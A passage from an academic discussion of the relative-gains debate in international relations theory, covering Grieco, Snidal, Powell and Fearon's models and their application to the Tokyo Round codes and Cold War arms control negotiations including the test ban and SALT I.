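| Duration | A long-lasting agreement makes cooperation more likely | The gap in gains matters more than how long the agreement lasts |
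| Number of partners | Fewer partners make bargaining and safeguards easier | More partners reduce the danger of unequal gains |
| Benefits that spill into other fields | Larger total gains encourage cooperation | A larger possible imbalance discourages cooperation |

The conflict is clearest over how long an agreement should last. A long agreement deters cheating by lengthening the shadow of the future, but it also gives a small yearly gap in gains more time to accumulate. A state that fears falling behind therefore has reason to want an agreement it can leave. The two views also differ on spillovers, such as when cooperation in industry helps each side's military. Institutionalists expect spillovers to deter cheating because a cheat would have more to lose, but realists worry that they give the partner another way to pull ahead.

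These expectations are more useful than a general claim that states care about relative gains, because records of negotiations can provide evidence for or against them. They are also hard to test one at a time. A government may prefer a short agreement because it fears a gap, because it is unsure whether the agreement will work, or because it expects better terms later.

### The Tokyo Round codes

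In *Cooperation among Nations*, first published in 1990, Grieco (2018) tested the two theories on the non-tariff codes of the Tokyo Round. These codes governed matters such as how customs officials value imports, what technical standards products must meet and how governments buy goods.

The study covers 1980 to 1987. It separates compliance and dispute settlement, where a government might accuse another of breaking a rule it had accepted, from rule construction, the continuing work of interpreting and extending the codes. Grieco examined each in its own chapter before comparing the record with the two theories. If fear of cheating holds governments back, trouble should centre on suspected violations and weak enforcement. Governments held back by unequal gains should resist rules that would help their partners more, even when they expect those partners to obey.

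Grieco concluded that realism explained the record better. In his account, the European Community was the main party resisting stronger rules on technical barriers and government purchasing. He attributed this mostly to concern that the United States would gain more from the rules, and much less to fear that the Americans would cheat.

The setting looks like a hard test for Grieco's theory. The United States and most members of the Community were military allies, and the dispute was about trade, so k should have been low. If relative gains caused trouble even there, they should matter more between rivals bargaining over weapons. But the setting also favoured his theory in one respect, because the codes had committees and dispute procedures, and Lipson thought the Tokyo Round had made non-tariff barriers easier to see. Where institutions have already reduced the danger of cheating, the remaining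 disagreements will tend to be about terms. The study can therefore support the claim that relative gains obstruct well-monitored cooperation, but it does not show that they are generally a greater obstacle than cheating.

Relative-gains objections are also hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining, a criticism Fearon made of Grieco's trade evidence. Grieco's formula suggests a test. If V stays fixed, a state concerned with relative gains becomes more willing to sign when its partner's gain falls. A government that wants only a larger gain for itself should be indifferent to a change that hurts its partner but leaves its own gain the same. Evidence that European negotiators welcomed such changes would support Grieco much more strongly than evidence that they bargained hard.

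### Side payments and balanced concessions

Grieco thought governments could deal with unequal gains by balancing their concessions, or by having the side that gains more compensate the other with a side payment. He took an example of balancing from the realist Hans Morgenthau. When Prussia, Austria and Russia partitioned Poland in 1772, 1793 and 1795, they divided the territory so that the distribution of power among the three stayed roughly the same. Cooperation succeeded because no partner moved ahead of the others.

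The formula shows how large a side payment must be. In the agreement with gains of 25 and 60, each unit the partner hands over raises the state's gain by 1 and narrows the gap by 2. With k at 1, a payment of about 3.3 raises U from −10 to zero. With k at 2, the payment must be 9. The payment never needs to exceed 17.5, however sensitive the state is, because that amount splits the gains equally. The partner would still keep 42.5, far more than it gets without an agreement.

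The possibility of transferring gains limits Grieco's argument considerably. If two states benefit jointly from an agreement and can transfer gains freely, some division should satisfy both. Unequal gains can block a verified agreement only if something prevents that transfer. The gains might consist of technical knowledge or a stronger strategic position, which a government cannot easily convert into cash for its partner. The partners may disagree about how large the gap is, or the one ahead may refuse to give up its advantage. Paying in instalments can also bring back the fear of cheating, because the richer partner might stop paying.

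### Lieshout's objections

Robert Lieshout accepted realism's basic tenets but thought Grieco's conclusion from them was too pessimistic. He objected first that Grieco leaves out the status quo, meaning what a state expects if it does not cooperate. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it will, but it will still join if the alliance saves it from certain destruction by a common enemy. A state will also reject an agreement that favours it over its partner if it would do better without one.

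A numerical example shows why the state must compare the alliance with staying out. Suppose the alliance leaves the state with 25 and its ally with 60. If the state stays out, an enemy inflicts a loss of 100 on it, and the potential ally stays at 0. With k at 1, U is −10 for the alliance and −200 for staying out. If the state refused whenever U was negative, it would reject the alliance and be destroyed.

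Measuring V and W as changes from what would happen without the agreement can resolve this objection. The state then gains 125 from the alliance, its ally gains 60, and U is 190, which is the difference between −10 and −200. The result now depends on the forecast of what would happen without an agreement. A government that expects its rival to race ahead anyway may welcome an agreement that only slows its own decline, even if the final position looks unequal.

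Lieshout also found that the formula contradicts Grieco's verbal rule. Under the 1988 rule, a state refuses whenever it expects its partner to gain more, so it must reject a gain of 25 if its partner would gain 60. Under the formula, it accepts if k is 0.7. The conflict is clearer when the gap is small. If the partner would gain 26, the rule still implies refusal, while the formula implies acceptance unless k exceeds 25. Grieco introduced k to represent an added difficulty for cooperation, but when k is low, the formula allows some agreements that violate his rule.

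Lieshout concluded that the function was an inadequate account of realist states. It may be more sensible to keep the function and drop the stricter rule, as Grieco partly did when he added the word "substantially" in 1990. Unequal gains then count against an agreement, but a large enough benefit can outweigh them. This is easier to reconcile with the many unequal agreements that states sign, but whether a gap predicts refusal then depends on k and on the size of the gap.

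Lieshout proposed giving a weight λ (the Greek letter lambda, between 0 and 1) to the state's own gain and the remaining weight to the difference between the two gains. Leaving aside the probabilities and future periods in his version, this gives λV + (1 − λ)(V − W). This is Grieco's formula on another scale, with λ equal to 1/(1 + k), so both versions produce the same decisions. For example, a k of 0.7 corresponds to a λ of about 0.59. Lieshout's changes were to the comparison with the status quo and the explanation of when a state is sensitive to the difference in gains.

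Grieco expected states to worry most about a partner gaining more than they do when the two are close together and nearly equal in power. A much stronger state has little to fear from a weak partner's progress, and the weak one will be reluctant to provoke it. Between near equals, even a small gain by one may threaten the other's position, particularly if neither can predict what its partner will do. So the states whose agreements would matter most to the balance of power may also find it hardest to agree.

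Lieshout also disagreed with Grieco about institutions. He argued that as states specialise within a successful regime, they invest in it and depend on it more, which makes them more concerned with their own payoff and less sensitive to their partner's. If he is right, an institution can expose cheating and, once states have begun to cooperate, lower k over time. But specialisation also makes states more vulnerable to one another, so a realist could expect k to rise instead.

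Snidal and Powell had already offered models in which the effect of relative gains varied with circumstances. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell's model, though constructive, omitted important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

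## When does an unequal gain block an agreement?

States sign many unequal agreements, and a theory should predict which ones they will refuse. Grieco's formula can only describe refusals, because it takes a state's sensitivity to its partner's gains as given. In the 1990s, Duncan Snidal, Robert Powell and James Fearon each supplied part of the answer. Snidal looked at how many states are competing, Powell at whether the partner could profit from using force, and Fearon at why the side that gains more does not compensate the other.

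### Two rivals or many

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal agreed with realists that concern over relative gains hinders cooperation between two states, but concluded that this effect weakens when more than two states compete.

The standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs can illustrate both findings, although the numbers that follow are not Snidal's. Suppose each state subtracts r times its partner's points from its own. A state with r = 0 cares only about its own points, and one with r = 1 cares only about the margin between the two. (In Grieco's terms, r is k/(1 + k), so a k of 1 corresponds to an r of 0.5.) Cheating alone is still worth 5, because the partner gets 0 and there is nothing to subtract. Joint cooperation is now worth 3 − 3r, and joint defection 1 − r. If punishment begins after one round and lasts for good, cooperation needs

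**δ ≥ (2 + 3r)/(4 + r).**

To sustain cooperation, states must value the next round's payoffs at no less than a certain fraction of this round's. That fraction is 0.5 when each state cares only about its own gains (r = 0), 0.78 at r = 0.5, and 1 when each cares only about the margin between its gains and the other's (r = 1). Two states that care only about the margin therefore cannot sustain cooperation, however patient they are, because any discounting of the future puts them below the threshold.

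Now suppose there are five states. Each plays the game separately with each of the others and compares its total with the average total of its four rivals. When A cheats B out of 3 points, its rivals' average total falls by only 0.75. The weight on B's payoff is effectively r/4, and the threshold at r = 1 falls from 1 to 0.65.

| Number of competing states | Lowest δ if r = 0.5 | Lowest δ if r = 1 |
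|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

When a state has more than one competitor, it can also lose by staying out of an agreement. Suppose three states care only about their margin over the average of their rivals, and A and C sign a deal that raises each of them from 1 point to 3 while B refuses to join. A gains 2 points and its rivals' average rises by 1, so A moves ahead. B gains nothing and falls 2 points behind the average. The concern about relative gains that would keep two states from cooperating now gives B a reason to ask to join. A would sign even if the deal gave it 2 extra points and C 3, since it would still gain half a point on the average, but it would refuse that deal if C were its only rival, because it would fall 1 point behind.

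These results depend on each state worrying about all its rivals equally. If A fears only B, adding C, D and E doesn't make an agreement between A and B any easier to reach, though A can freely make agreements with the other three. Snidal made a similar concession, accepting that relative gains could still influence who cooperates with whom if a few states dominate international politics.

Analysts can also easily count the wrong states. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, complained that theorists who linked cooperation to the number of actors had left it unclear whether to count everyone who might cooperate, everyone who negotiates, or only those who finally agree. Snidal's argument is about competitors, whether or not they sign. Even in a treaty with a hundred members, relative gains may matter between only two of them if no others could threaten each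 other.

Snidal also found that concern over relative gains harms cooperation much less if the states do not face a Prisoner's Dilemma in absolute terms. Suppose that in a Stag Hunt, joint cooperation gives each state 4 points and joint defection 2, while a state that defects alone gets 3 and leaves its partner with 0. A state that counts only its own points has no reason to cheat. At r = 0.5, joint cooperation is worth 2 and cheating is worth 3, so concern over relative gains turns the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the δ needed to sustain cooperation is only 0.5, compared with 0.78 in the original Prisoner's Dilemma at the same r.

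The extra temptation to cheat in both games means that monitoring has to catch cheating sooner. With δ at 0.9 and the original payoffs, two states that ignore each other's gains can tolerate a delay of six rounds before cheating is caught. At r = 0.5, two states can tolerate a delay of only two rounds, though five competing states can tolerate five. A government that blames a failed treaty on weak inspection may therefore be right, even if rivalry over relative position made strong inspection necessary.

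### Where the concern comes from

Snidal's illustration still assumes that states dislike their partners' gains. In his 1991 article, Powell set out to explain that dislike by the constraints states face.

Miller illustrates the point with firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm in a competitive market both maximise profit, and they attribute the differences in behaviour to the conditions each firm faces. Miller argues that if theorists change their assumptions about what states want whenever they need to explain different behaviour, evidence about that behaviour cannot settle their dispute.

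In Powell's model, states care only about their own payoffs, but a state that gains more than its partner can later turn that advantage into military force. Each state must therefore consider its partner's gain, because it affects how much of its own the state will be able to keep.

Suppose A and B each hold half of a prize worth 100, such as a disputed territory. They are equally strong, so each has a 50% chance of winning the whole prize in a war. Neither attacks, because each already has 50, and war would bring it 50 on average, minus its losses from fighting.

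The agreement discussed earlier gives A a gain of 25 and B a gain of 60. If each point of the gap between their gains adds half a percentage point to B's chance of winning a war, the gap of 35 raises that chance from 50% to 67.5%.

If war reduces each side's payoff by 10, B expects 67.5 − 10, or 57.5, from attacking. That is more than the 50 it holds, so it attacks. A then expects 32.5 − 10, or 22.5, which is 27.5 less than it holds now. That loss is larger than the 25 the agreement is worth to A, so A refuses to sign. If war reduces each side's payoff by 20, B expects only 47.5 from attacking and does not attack, so A signs and keeps its gain of 25.

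A wants the same things in both cases, and B's gain of 60 never enters A's payoff directly. But an observer who didn't know about the threat of war and used Grieco's formula to explain A's decisions would conclude that A's sensitivity had changed. The table shows what that observer would infer, with A's own gain kept at 25.

| Cost of war to each side | Largest gain for B that A will accept | Sensitivity (k) the observer would infer |
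|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 65 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 85 | 0.42 |
| 50 | Any | 0 |

In the bottom row, B has no reason to attack even if it is certain to win, because it would lose 50 to gain 50. A can then ignore the gap, as institutionalists assume states do. When war causes smaller losses, A behaves more like the state that realists describe. The example illustrates, on a small scale, Powell's claim that many of the differences between the two schools appear as special cases of his model.

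In his 1994 review, Powell suggested that Grieco's formula could serve as a "reduced form", a shortcut that gives the result of a fuller model without showing how it comes about. He doubted that Grieco saw it that way, because Grieco seemed to claim that every state's utility function must include a term for relative gains. The example supports Powell, because the formula works well enough while the cost of war stays the same but doesn't show that k will change when that cost does.

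However, A may sign even when war would do little damage. If war reduced each side's payoff by only 5, B would attack after the agreement and A would lose 22.5. A would still have gained 25 from the agreement, so it would sign and expect to fight. This result depends partly on the chosen numbers, and a government that feared for its survival would not sign. Still, A's decision depends on how its expected loss compares with its gain, as well as on whether B will attack.

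Powell (1996) later related the risk of war to the gap between the distribution of power and the status quo. A state has little to gain from fighting when its existing share is close to what it could expect to win. In the example, the agreement creates a gap of 17.5, because B holds 50 but could expect to win 67.5 before costs. B attacks if war would cost it less than 17.5.

### What a stronger partner could demand

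The example assumes that A and B cannot reach a settlement once B is stronger. This is a strong assumption, because war would take 10 from each side's expected payoff, and both would do better to divide the prize peacefully. B would accept any share above 57.5, and A would give up as much as 77.5 to avoid fighting.

| B's share after a peaceful settlement | What A gives up | A's overall result from signing | Does A sign? |
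|---|---|---|---|
| 57.5 (the least B would accept) | 7.5 | +17.5 | Yes |
| 67.5 (halfway) | 17.5 | +7.5 | Yes |
| 77.5 (the most A would concede) | 27.5 | −2.5 | No |

If A expects small concessions to keep the peace, it can sign the unequal agreement and hand back part of the benefit later. It refuses only if it expects B to take nearly everything it could extract by threatening war. The argument therefore doesn't require a war to occur, since A may refuse because it fears future demands. But A must fear losing something specific that B could take, and B's threat must be credible. When war costs 20, B would be worse off if it attacked, so A can reject its demands.

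A settlement may also fail to last, because if the territory that A concedes makes B even stronger, B can return with a larger demand. A would make the first concession only if it believed that this would satisfy B, and a government that expects to become stronger has trouble convincing others that it will be satisfied.

Miller makes a broader argument, inspired by Wagner. He says the debate misses the point because two states dividing a good can only gain at each other's expense, so every gain is relative. This is true of the prize of 100 in the example, where each point B takes is a point A loses, but not of the agreement, which creates 85 points of new value. Powell connects the prize and the agreement by showing how a state might turn down a share of new value to protect its share of an existing prize.

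### Why retaliation may not help

Fearon classified this difficulty as a commitment problem, meaning that a state cannot bind itself not to use a future advantage against its partner. Before the agreement, B would promise never to attack, since the promise could bring it a gain of 60. After the agreement, B does 7.5 better by attacking than by keeping its promise. A can see this in advance, so it refuses the agreement, and B loses more than A does as a result.

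Fearon grouped this problem with the cheating problem that institutionalists study, because in both cases states lose a joint benefit when they cannot make a credible promise. But he argued that tit for tat can fail to solve the problem here, because the agreement has already changed the balance of power by the time B acts. A can withdraw, but B keeps the strength it has built with its gains.

Better inspection does not solve the problem either. If B later demands territory, it may break a general promise to live in peace, but it does not violate the limit that the inspectors check.

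Carrying out the agreement in stages can recover part of the benefit. Suppose A and B split it into seven equal steps, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. Each step widens the gap by 5 and raises B's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. After four steps, B has a 60% chance of winning and would expect to get 50 by attacking, the same amount it already holds. A can stop there with a gain of about 14.3, whereas it would gain nothing by refusing the whole agreement. This works only if A notices how far the balance has moved and neither side can complete the remaining steps alone. If the first step gives B a technology that it can develop by itself, stopping later will not help A.

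### Dividing the gains to preserve the balance

A state that cannot make binding promises can still compensate the other in advance. Fearon therefore added that relative gains block an agreement only if the states also cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves their current bargaining power.

In the example, B can solve the problem by giving A 7.5 of its gain at the start. A's gain becomes 32.5 and B's becomes 52.5, so the gap falls to 20 and B's chance of winning a war falls to 60%. The gains are still unequal, but attacking would now bring B no more than it already has. B makes this transfer because it would otherwise lose the entire 60, and A signs because it no longer expects an attack.

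Fearon recognises a relative-gains problem only if, under every possible division, at least one state prefers no agreement because it fears what the other will later do with its advantage. A's refusal of the 25 and 60 split does not qualify if B could have offered better terms. To show that relative gains defeated an agreement, a historian must explain why no other split would have worked. Fearon noted that supporters of the argument had not said when to expect every division to fail, though their argument depends on it.

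He suggested two possible explanations. One is that the states cannot agree on how to divide the benefits, in which case relative-gains concerns block an agreement only when there is also a bargaining problem. The other is that both states are very averse to risk and do not know who will gain more. A split that looks even in advance may then leave either of them dangerously behind. They could agree that whoever gains more will compensate the other, but that state would by then be stronger and might refuse to pay.

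A money payment may also increase A's total gain without stopping B's advantage from growing. In the example, money helps because it takes strength from B and gives the same amount to A. If B's military advantage came entirely from knowledge it had gained, and A could not turn the payment into arms, B could pay 7.5 and still have a 67.5% chance of winning.

### Bargaining as a third obstacle

Any payment from B to A between 7.5 and 27.5 keeps the peace, because neither side gets far enough ahead to profit from war. At 7.5, A gains 32.5 and B gains 52.5. At 27.5, the figures are reversed. Both states prefer every payment in this range to having no agreement, but A wants a high payment and B wants a low one. This bargaining problem can delay the agreement even if neither state fears cheating or a future attack.

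Fearon argued that almost every attempt at cooperation begins with a coordination problem, in which states bargain over which of several acceptable agreements to adopt. They usually then face a Prisoner's Dilemma in enforcing the one they chose. Theorists had previously asked which of the two problems a given issue posed.

His model has two states and two possible agreements. Each state prefers a different agreement, but both would rather have either one than none. In the bargaining phase, each holds out for the agreement it prefers, and both suffer losses from having no agreement until one concedes. In the enforcement phase, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the chosen agreement sets the payoffs for cooperation. If a breach is discovered, cooperation ends permanently.

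An unequal gain can undermine an agreement even when neither state cares about its relative position. Fearon found that unequal agreements are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the side with the worse terms has less to lose by breaking them. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, if cooperation gives each state 3 points, both need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5 to keep the agreement. If it gives one state 2 and the other 4, the disadvantaged state needs at least 0.75.

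A long shadow of the future gives states more reason to hold out for better terms, which complicates the usual view that it helps cooperation. A patient state values the better terms over many years and loses little by waiting a while to get them. In Fearon's numerical example, each state's yearly payoff is -5 without an agreement, 0 under the worse agreement and 1 under the better one. The difference between the two agreements is small compared with the loss from deadlock. The table extends his example to other discount factors.

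| Approximate yearly discount factor (δ) | Expected delay before agreement | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 6 months | 86% |
| 0.90 | 1 year | 63% |
| 0.95 | 2 years | 39% |
| 0.98 | 5 years | 18% |

The figures are for the slowest equilibrium in the model, and in others one state may concede at once. Fearon also acknowledged that a model with only two possible agreements leaves out compromise. If states can make any offer and know each other's interests, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. Delay can still occur when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a state can then hold out to show that it is able to wait.

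Trade talks have had delays of this kind. In the Kennedy Round, held under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, negotiators made the decisive concessions in May 1967, shortly before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. During the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argued that both expected the final rules to bind them for a long time, which made the terms worth fighting over. He contrasted these talks with short-term arrangements, such as joint intervention in currency markets, which governments tend to settle quickly.

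These examples fit Fearon's model but don't prove it. Complex subjects and domestic politics also slow negotiations, and Fearon had no direct measure of how much governments valued the future. Still, his argument implies that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, because it makes the agreement more durable and so gives each side more reason to insist on favourable terms.

Having more parties can also reduce this obstacle, because if one state holds out, the others may go ahead without it. When talks on the Single European Act stalled over British objections in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area between themselves. The threat gave Britain a reason to settle, but it would not have worked if the others had needed Britain for any agreement to be worthwhile. Similarly, extra competitors do little to reassure a state that fears one particular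 rival.

### Grieco's reply

In their 1993 exchange, Grieco, Powell and Snidal did not settle how general the relative-gains problem is. Grieco objected that Snidal had assumed the realist argument away. Snidal responded with another proof, meant to show that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disputed. Powell defended trying different assumptions about preferences and constraints. Snidal and Powell each presented their work as drawing on both realism and neoliberalism.

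Snidal's finding is evidence against the general claim that anarchy makes relative gains a constant barrier to agreement. It gives much less reason to expect agreement where two states are far ahead of everyone else, as Snidal himself said. The disagreement over his assumptions therefore matters most in intermediate cases, where several powers compete but some threaten each other more than others do.

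Grieco's objection that Powell had left out important sources of sensitivity is harder to assess, because constraints can account for some of the conditions Grieco listed. He expected states to worry more when a partner can easily turn its gains into capabilities. In the example, B gains half a percentage point of military advantage from each point of the gap. If it gained a quarter of a point instead, its chance of winning would rise only to 58.75%, it would not attack even at a war cost of 10, and A would sign.

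Grieco also expected a state in decline to be more sensitive to unequal gains. Suppose A has weakened, so that B has a 55% chance of winning a war before any agreement, although each still holds half the prize. The agreement would raise B's chance to 72.5%. At a war cost of 20, B would then attack, so A would refuse terms that it would have accepted when the two were equal. The danger of force can thus explain a fear of decline without a separate dislike of falling behind. Other sources of sensitivity, such as a government's worry that its partner will gain influence in unrelated fields, may not fit the model so easily.

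Grieco replied on the division of gains in a chapter for Baldwin's 1993 volume. He wrote, in a passage Fearon quotes, that "In the real world states can and sometimes do receive unequal gains". Grieco added that it was implausible that states would resolve the problem through bargaining as a matter of course.

Grieco is right that states gain unequally from agreements, but this does not help his case much. States have actually made these agreements, which shows that governments can tolerate a gap and counts against his original rule that a state refuses whenever it expects its partner to gain more. His doubt that governments can routinely compensate a partner that gains less is a better argument. A government may be unable to transfer the kind of benefit that worries its partner, or the two may disagree about its value. But the obstacle then depends on the particular benefits at stake, and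 Grieco would have to show in each case that they could not be divided.

Milner's criticism applies to all these theorists. They explained cooperation mainly through the international system and neglected domestic politics, although their hypotheses rested on unstated assumptions about it. Anarchy cannot by itself explain why some states feel more vulnerable than others. Milner pointed out that people in New York City and in Princeton, New Jersey, are not equally secure, though they live under the same government. In Powell's model, much depends on whether the partner will turn its gains into arms and how much its leaders would lose in a war. Both depend on who governs and what the public will tolerate, so two governments facing the same balance of power could reasonably reach different decisions about the same treaty.

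Grieco's Tokyo Round study is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Powell's model. War between the United States and the European Community was out of the question, and Fearon notes that Grieco seems to have accepted that military considerations were not at issue. The model would then predict little concern about relative gains, unless the Community feared economic coercion. If the Community refused rules because the Americans would gain more, Grieco was right that Powell had missed something important. If it was holding out for better terms, the case illustrates Fearon's bargaining problem.

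The evidence Fearon reviews favors the second reading, because he found little sign that European leaders expected the United States to use its gains against them. Grieco's argument is then narrower than the one he made in 1988. An unequal gain can block an agreement that both sides would obey, but this is most plausible between rivals who can turn the gain into a credible threat and cannot compensate for it in advance. Allied governments arguing over customs rules are unlikely to meet these conditions.

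## Which obstacle held back past arms agreements?

Fearon proposes a test of whether fear of cheating prevents an agreement. If it does, leaders should be unhappy that weak enforcement is keeping them from a valuable deal, and they should be looking for better ways to monitor their partners. He was answering the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, who argued that states mostly make shallow agreements because they could not enforce deeper ones. US–Soviet arms treaties fitted that pattern, since they did not greatly alter either side's arms policies. But two governments that did not want a deep treaty would also sign a shallow one, so applying the test requires evidence of what leaders wanted. That evidence is unusually good for the United States in the 1950s, because historians can read officials' private papers.

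### The Eisenhower administration

In public, the Truman and Eisenhower administrations said the obstacle was verification. They argued that arms limits would be unenforceable and dangerous without on-site inspection, which the Soviet Union refused. The 1957 disarmament talks show that the difficulty was real. The Soviet side proposed a first cut of 15% with only partial inspection. According to a State Department document, the American delegation replied that it did not know how many arms the Soviet Union had, so it could not tell what 15% would mean. A government that declared 1,000 tanks but owned 1,300 could scrap 150 in front of inspectors and still own more than it had declared.

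In private, many officials had other reasons to oppose disarmament. Dulles met Defense Department leaders in January 1955 to review American policy. In the *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955*, Robert Bowie, a State Department official, says the Defense position was that no disarmament of any kind would serve American security for the foreseeable future.

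Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Anderson gave two reasons. He expected the United States to keep an agreement more conscientiously than the Soviet Union, which is a fear of cheating. He also thought that under disarmament American industry would lose its ability to expand arms production rapidly, while a totalitarian state could more easily switch its factories back to making arms. Inspectors could not have solved this second problem because, by Anderson's reasoning, the Soviet Union would have rearmed faster even if it had renounced the treaty openly.

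One participant asked whether the group agreed with the Defense paper, which he read as saying that the United States should make its disarmament plan as unacceptable as possible to the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson rejected this idea and wanted a fair plan. General Herbert Loper, who had presented the paper, explained that the armed services believed no disarmament plan would serve American interests unless there was a basic change in Soviet intentions.

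The preference for arming was clearer by the end of the year. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant on disarmament, told Dulles over dinner that his staff thought substantial disarmament would not really be in the American interest. They wanted to stabilise arms near their present level, because the Soviet Union could reverse deep cuts more quickly than the United States could. Dulles (1955), in *Memorandum of a Conversation*, recorded replying that the government could not go on much longer "pretending that we were for reduction of armament" while finding excuses to postpone the issue.

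The military chiefs held similar views before and after this conversation. In the State Department's *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense* (1954), they called it most unrealistic to expect any agreement with the Soviet Union that would not seriously harm American security. They based this partly on past Soviet conduct, so their distrust is hard to separate from their fear of disadvantage. In *Memorandum From Twining to Gates*, their chairman, General Nathan Twining, described a later refusal that had less to do with trust. A joint State–Defense study had rejected immediate negotiations on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons and on halting long-range missile tests. Its stated reason was the harm to American security.

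The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose account Fearon discusses, concluded that most American officials doubted verification would work, but believed a build-up would serve the country better even if it did. He described their preferences as Deadlock, because they would rather risk an unlimited arms race than accept any agreement they thought possible with Moscow. If he is right, perfect monitoring would have removed the officials' public objection, but they would still have refused an agreement.

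Fearon thinks Deadlock may describe the arms talks but not the wider Cold War contest. Eisenhower and Dulles thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to tire of it first. In a memo of June 1955, Dulles wrote that "The Soviet Bloc economy cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He saw America's greater military potential as its best source of bargaining power and did not want to give it up for little in return. On this reading, Dulles was holding out for better terms. Evangelista gives more weight to the Joint Chiefs, who in his view did not mind the cost of the race and could block concessions. Fearon answers that the Chiefs had no formal veto, although their testimony to Congress could sometimes have the same effect.

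The Open Skies flights would not have required either side to cut its forces. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that American officials believed their country's openness already gave the Soviet Union an advantage, so they favoured cooperative monitoring. Washington would have learned far more than Moscow from flights over both countries. *Appendix Seven (Chapter Nine, Note 122)*, a supplement to a history of the period, describes the proposal as very one-sided and argues that the administration generally understood that Moscow would accept nothing less than parity.

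The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Eisenhower telling the Council that Khrushchev had approached him after the session at Geneva and called the plan impractical and mainly propaganda. The United States would have gained more from the plan even if both governments had complied fully. The Soviet refusal is therefore easier to explain by what the flights would have revealed than by a fear that the Americans would cheat.

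Some American officials did want an agreement. At the January 1955 meeting, Dulles recalled Eisenhower saying that if the world could get rid of nuclear weapons, he would not insist on cuts in conventional arms. Eisenhower reasoned that American industry, safe from nuclear attack, would deter a general war and help to win one. He was willing to accept an agreement partly because it would improve his country's relative position. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles in 1959, had a different reason. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower*, he urged a new start on general disarmament because the dangers of the arms race gave both sides a strong reason to stop. He added that the American ambassador in Moscow saw a real possibility that Khrushchev would accept total disarmament with full inspection.

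Better monitoring alone would probably not have produced an arms agreement in 1955. But the papers only partly fit relative-gains theory. Dulles hoped to profit from an advantage the United States already had, whereas Grieco's argument concerns an advantage that the agreement would give the other side. Anderson and Stassen came closer to Grieco, because they feared that equal cuts would leave the Soviet Union better placed to rearm. They also expected it to exploit that advantage by breaking the agreement, so their objection combined concern about relative gains with fear of cheating.

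### The test ban

Governments became more interested in arms control after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that whether a deal can be enforced matters only once both sides are open to one in principle, and that it took the crisis to make the threat of nuclear conflict clear.

By the summer of 1963, the superpowers had been negotiating over a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests for six years. They disagreed mainly over how many on-site inspections the Soviet Union would allow and how inspectors would carry them out. Distant instruments could detect many underground explosions but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. In early 1963 the Soviets offered three inspections a year, while the Americans demanded seven.

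A hypothetical case shows how much difference the four extra inspections might have made. Suppose instruments detect 30 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors choose at random which sites to visit. The last column uses the payoffs from the earlier deterrence example, with 3 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and δ at 0.9. It treats each year as one round and assumes the cheater carries out five secret tests a year.

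| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of five | Largest prize for cheating that this deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 43% | About 11 points |
| 7 | 23% | 76% | About 17 points |

In this example, the choice between three and seven inspections matters only if the secret tests are worth between 11 and 17 points to the cheat. Three are enough if the tests are worth less, and seven are too few if they are worth more. Real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first. Still, two officials with the same seismic data could disagree about how many inspections were needed because they disagreed about how much a cheat could learn from a few small explosions.

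The Soviet government objected to inspections because it did not trust American promises not to use them for spying. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied any such intention, Khrushchev compared inspectors to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese. The distrust was mutual, but the Americans feared hidden tests, whereas the Soviets feared what inspectors would learn while looking for them.

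The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Either side could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere, and could then resume its own tests. Kennedy, and probably Khrushchev, saw the treaty as only part of what they wanted, but it did not need the inspections that American senators demanded for a comprehensive ban.

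Here the fear of cheating clearly reshaped an agreement. The same two governments, facing the same balance of power, agreed to the limits they could check from home but not to the others. The American government also passes Fearon's test, because it had funded research on detecting underground explosions since about 1960.

One weakness of this comparison is that the partial ban also required less military sacrifice, since both sides could keep improving their warheads through underground tests. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Eisenhower, had warned that even a temporary halt to all testing would have severe repercussions for American weapons programmes. Diplomatic advantage was another consideration. In 1958 Dulles recommended that the government announce its readiness for an inspected suspension of tests in a way that would improve its position at a coming summit.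 A government might accept the partial ban because it was easy to verify, required giving up little, or looked good, and the treaty's success does not show which reason mattered most.

### SALT I

Reconnaissance satellites soon let the superpowers verify another kind of limit remotely. In 1964 they discussed freezing their strategic nuclear forces but failed to agree. The similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute that success to satellite surveillance developed in the meantime. The Soviet Union still refused to admit American inspectors, but it accepted verification by "national technical means", the treaty's euphemism for satellites and other remote surveillance.

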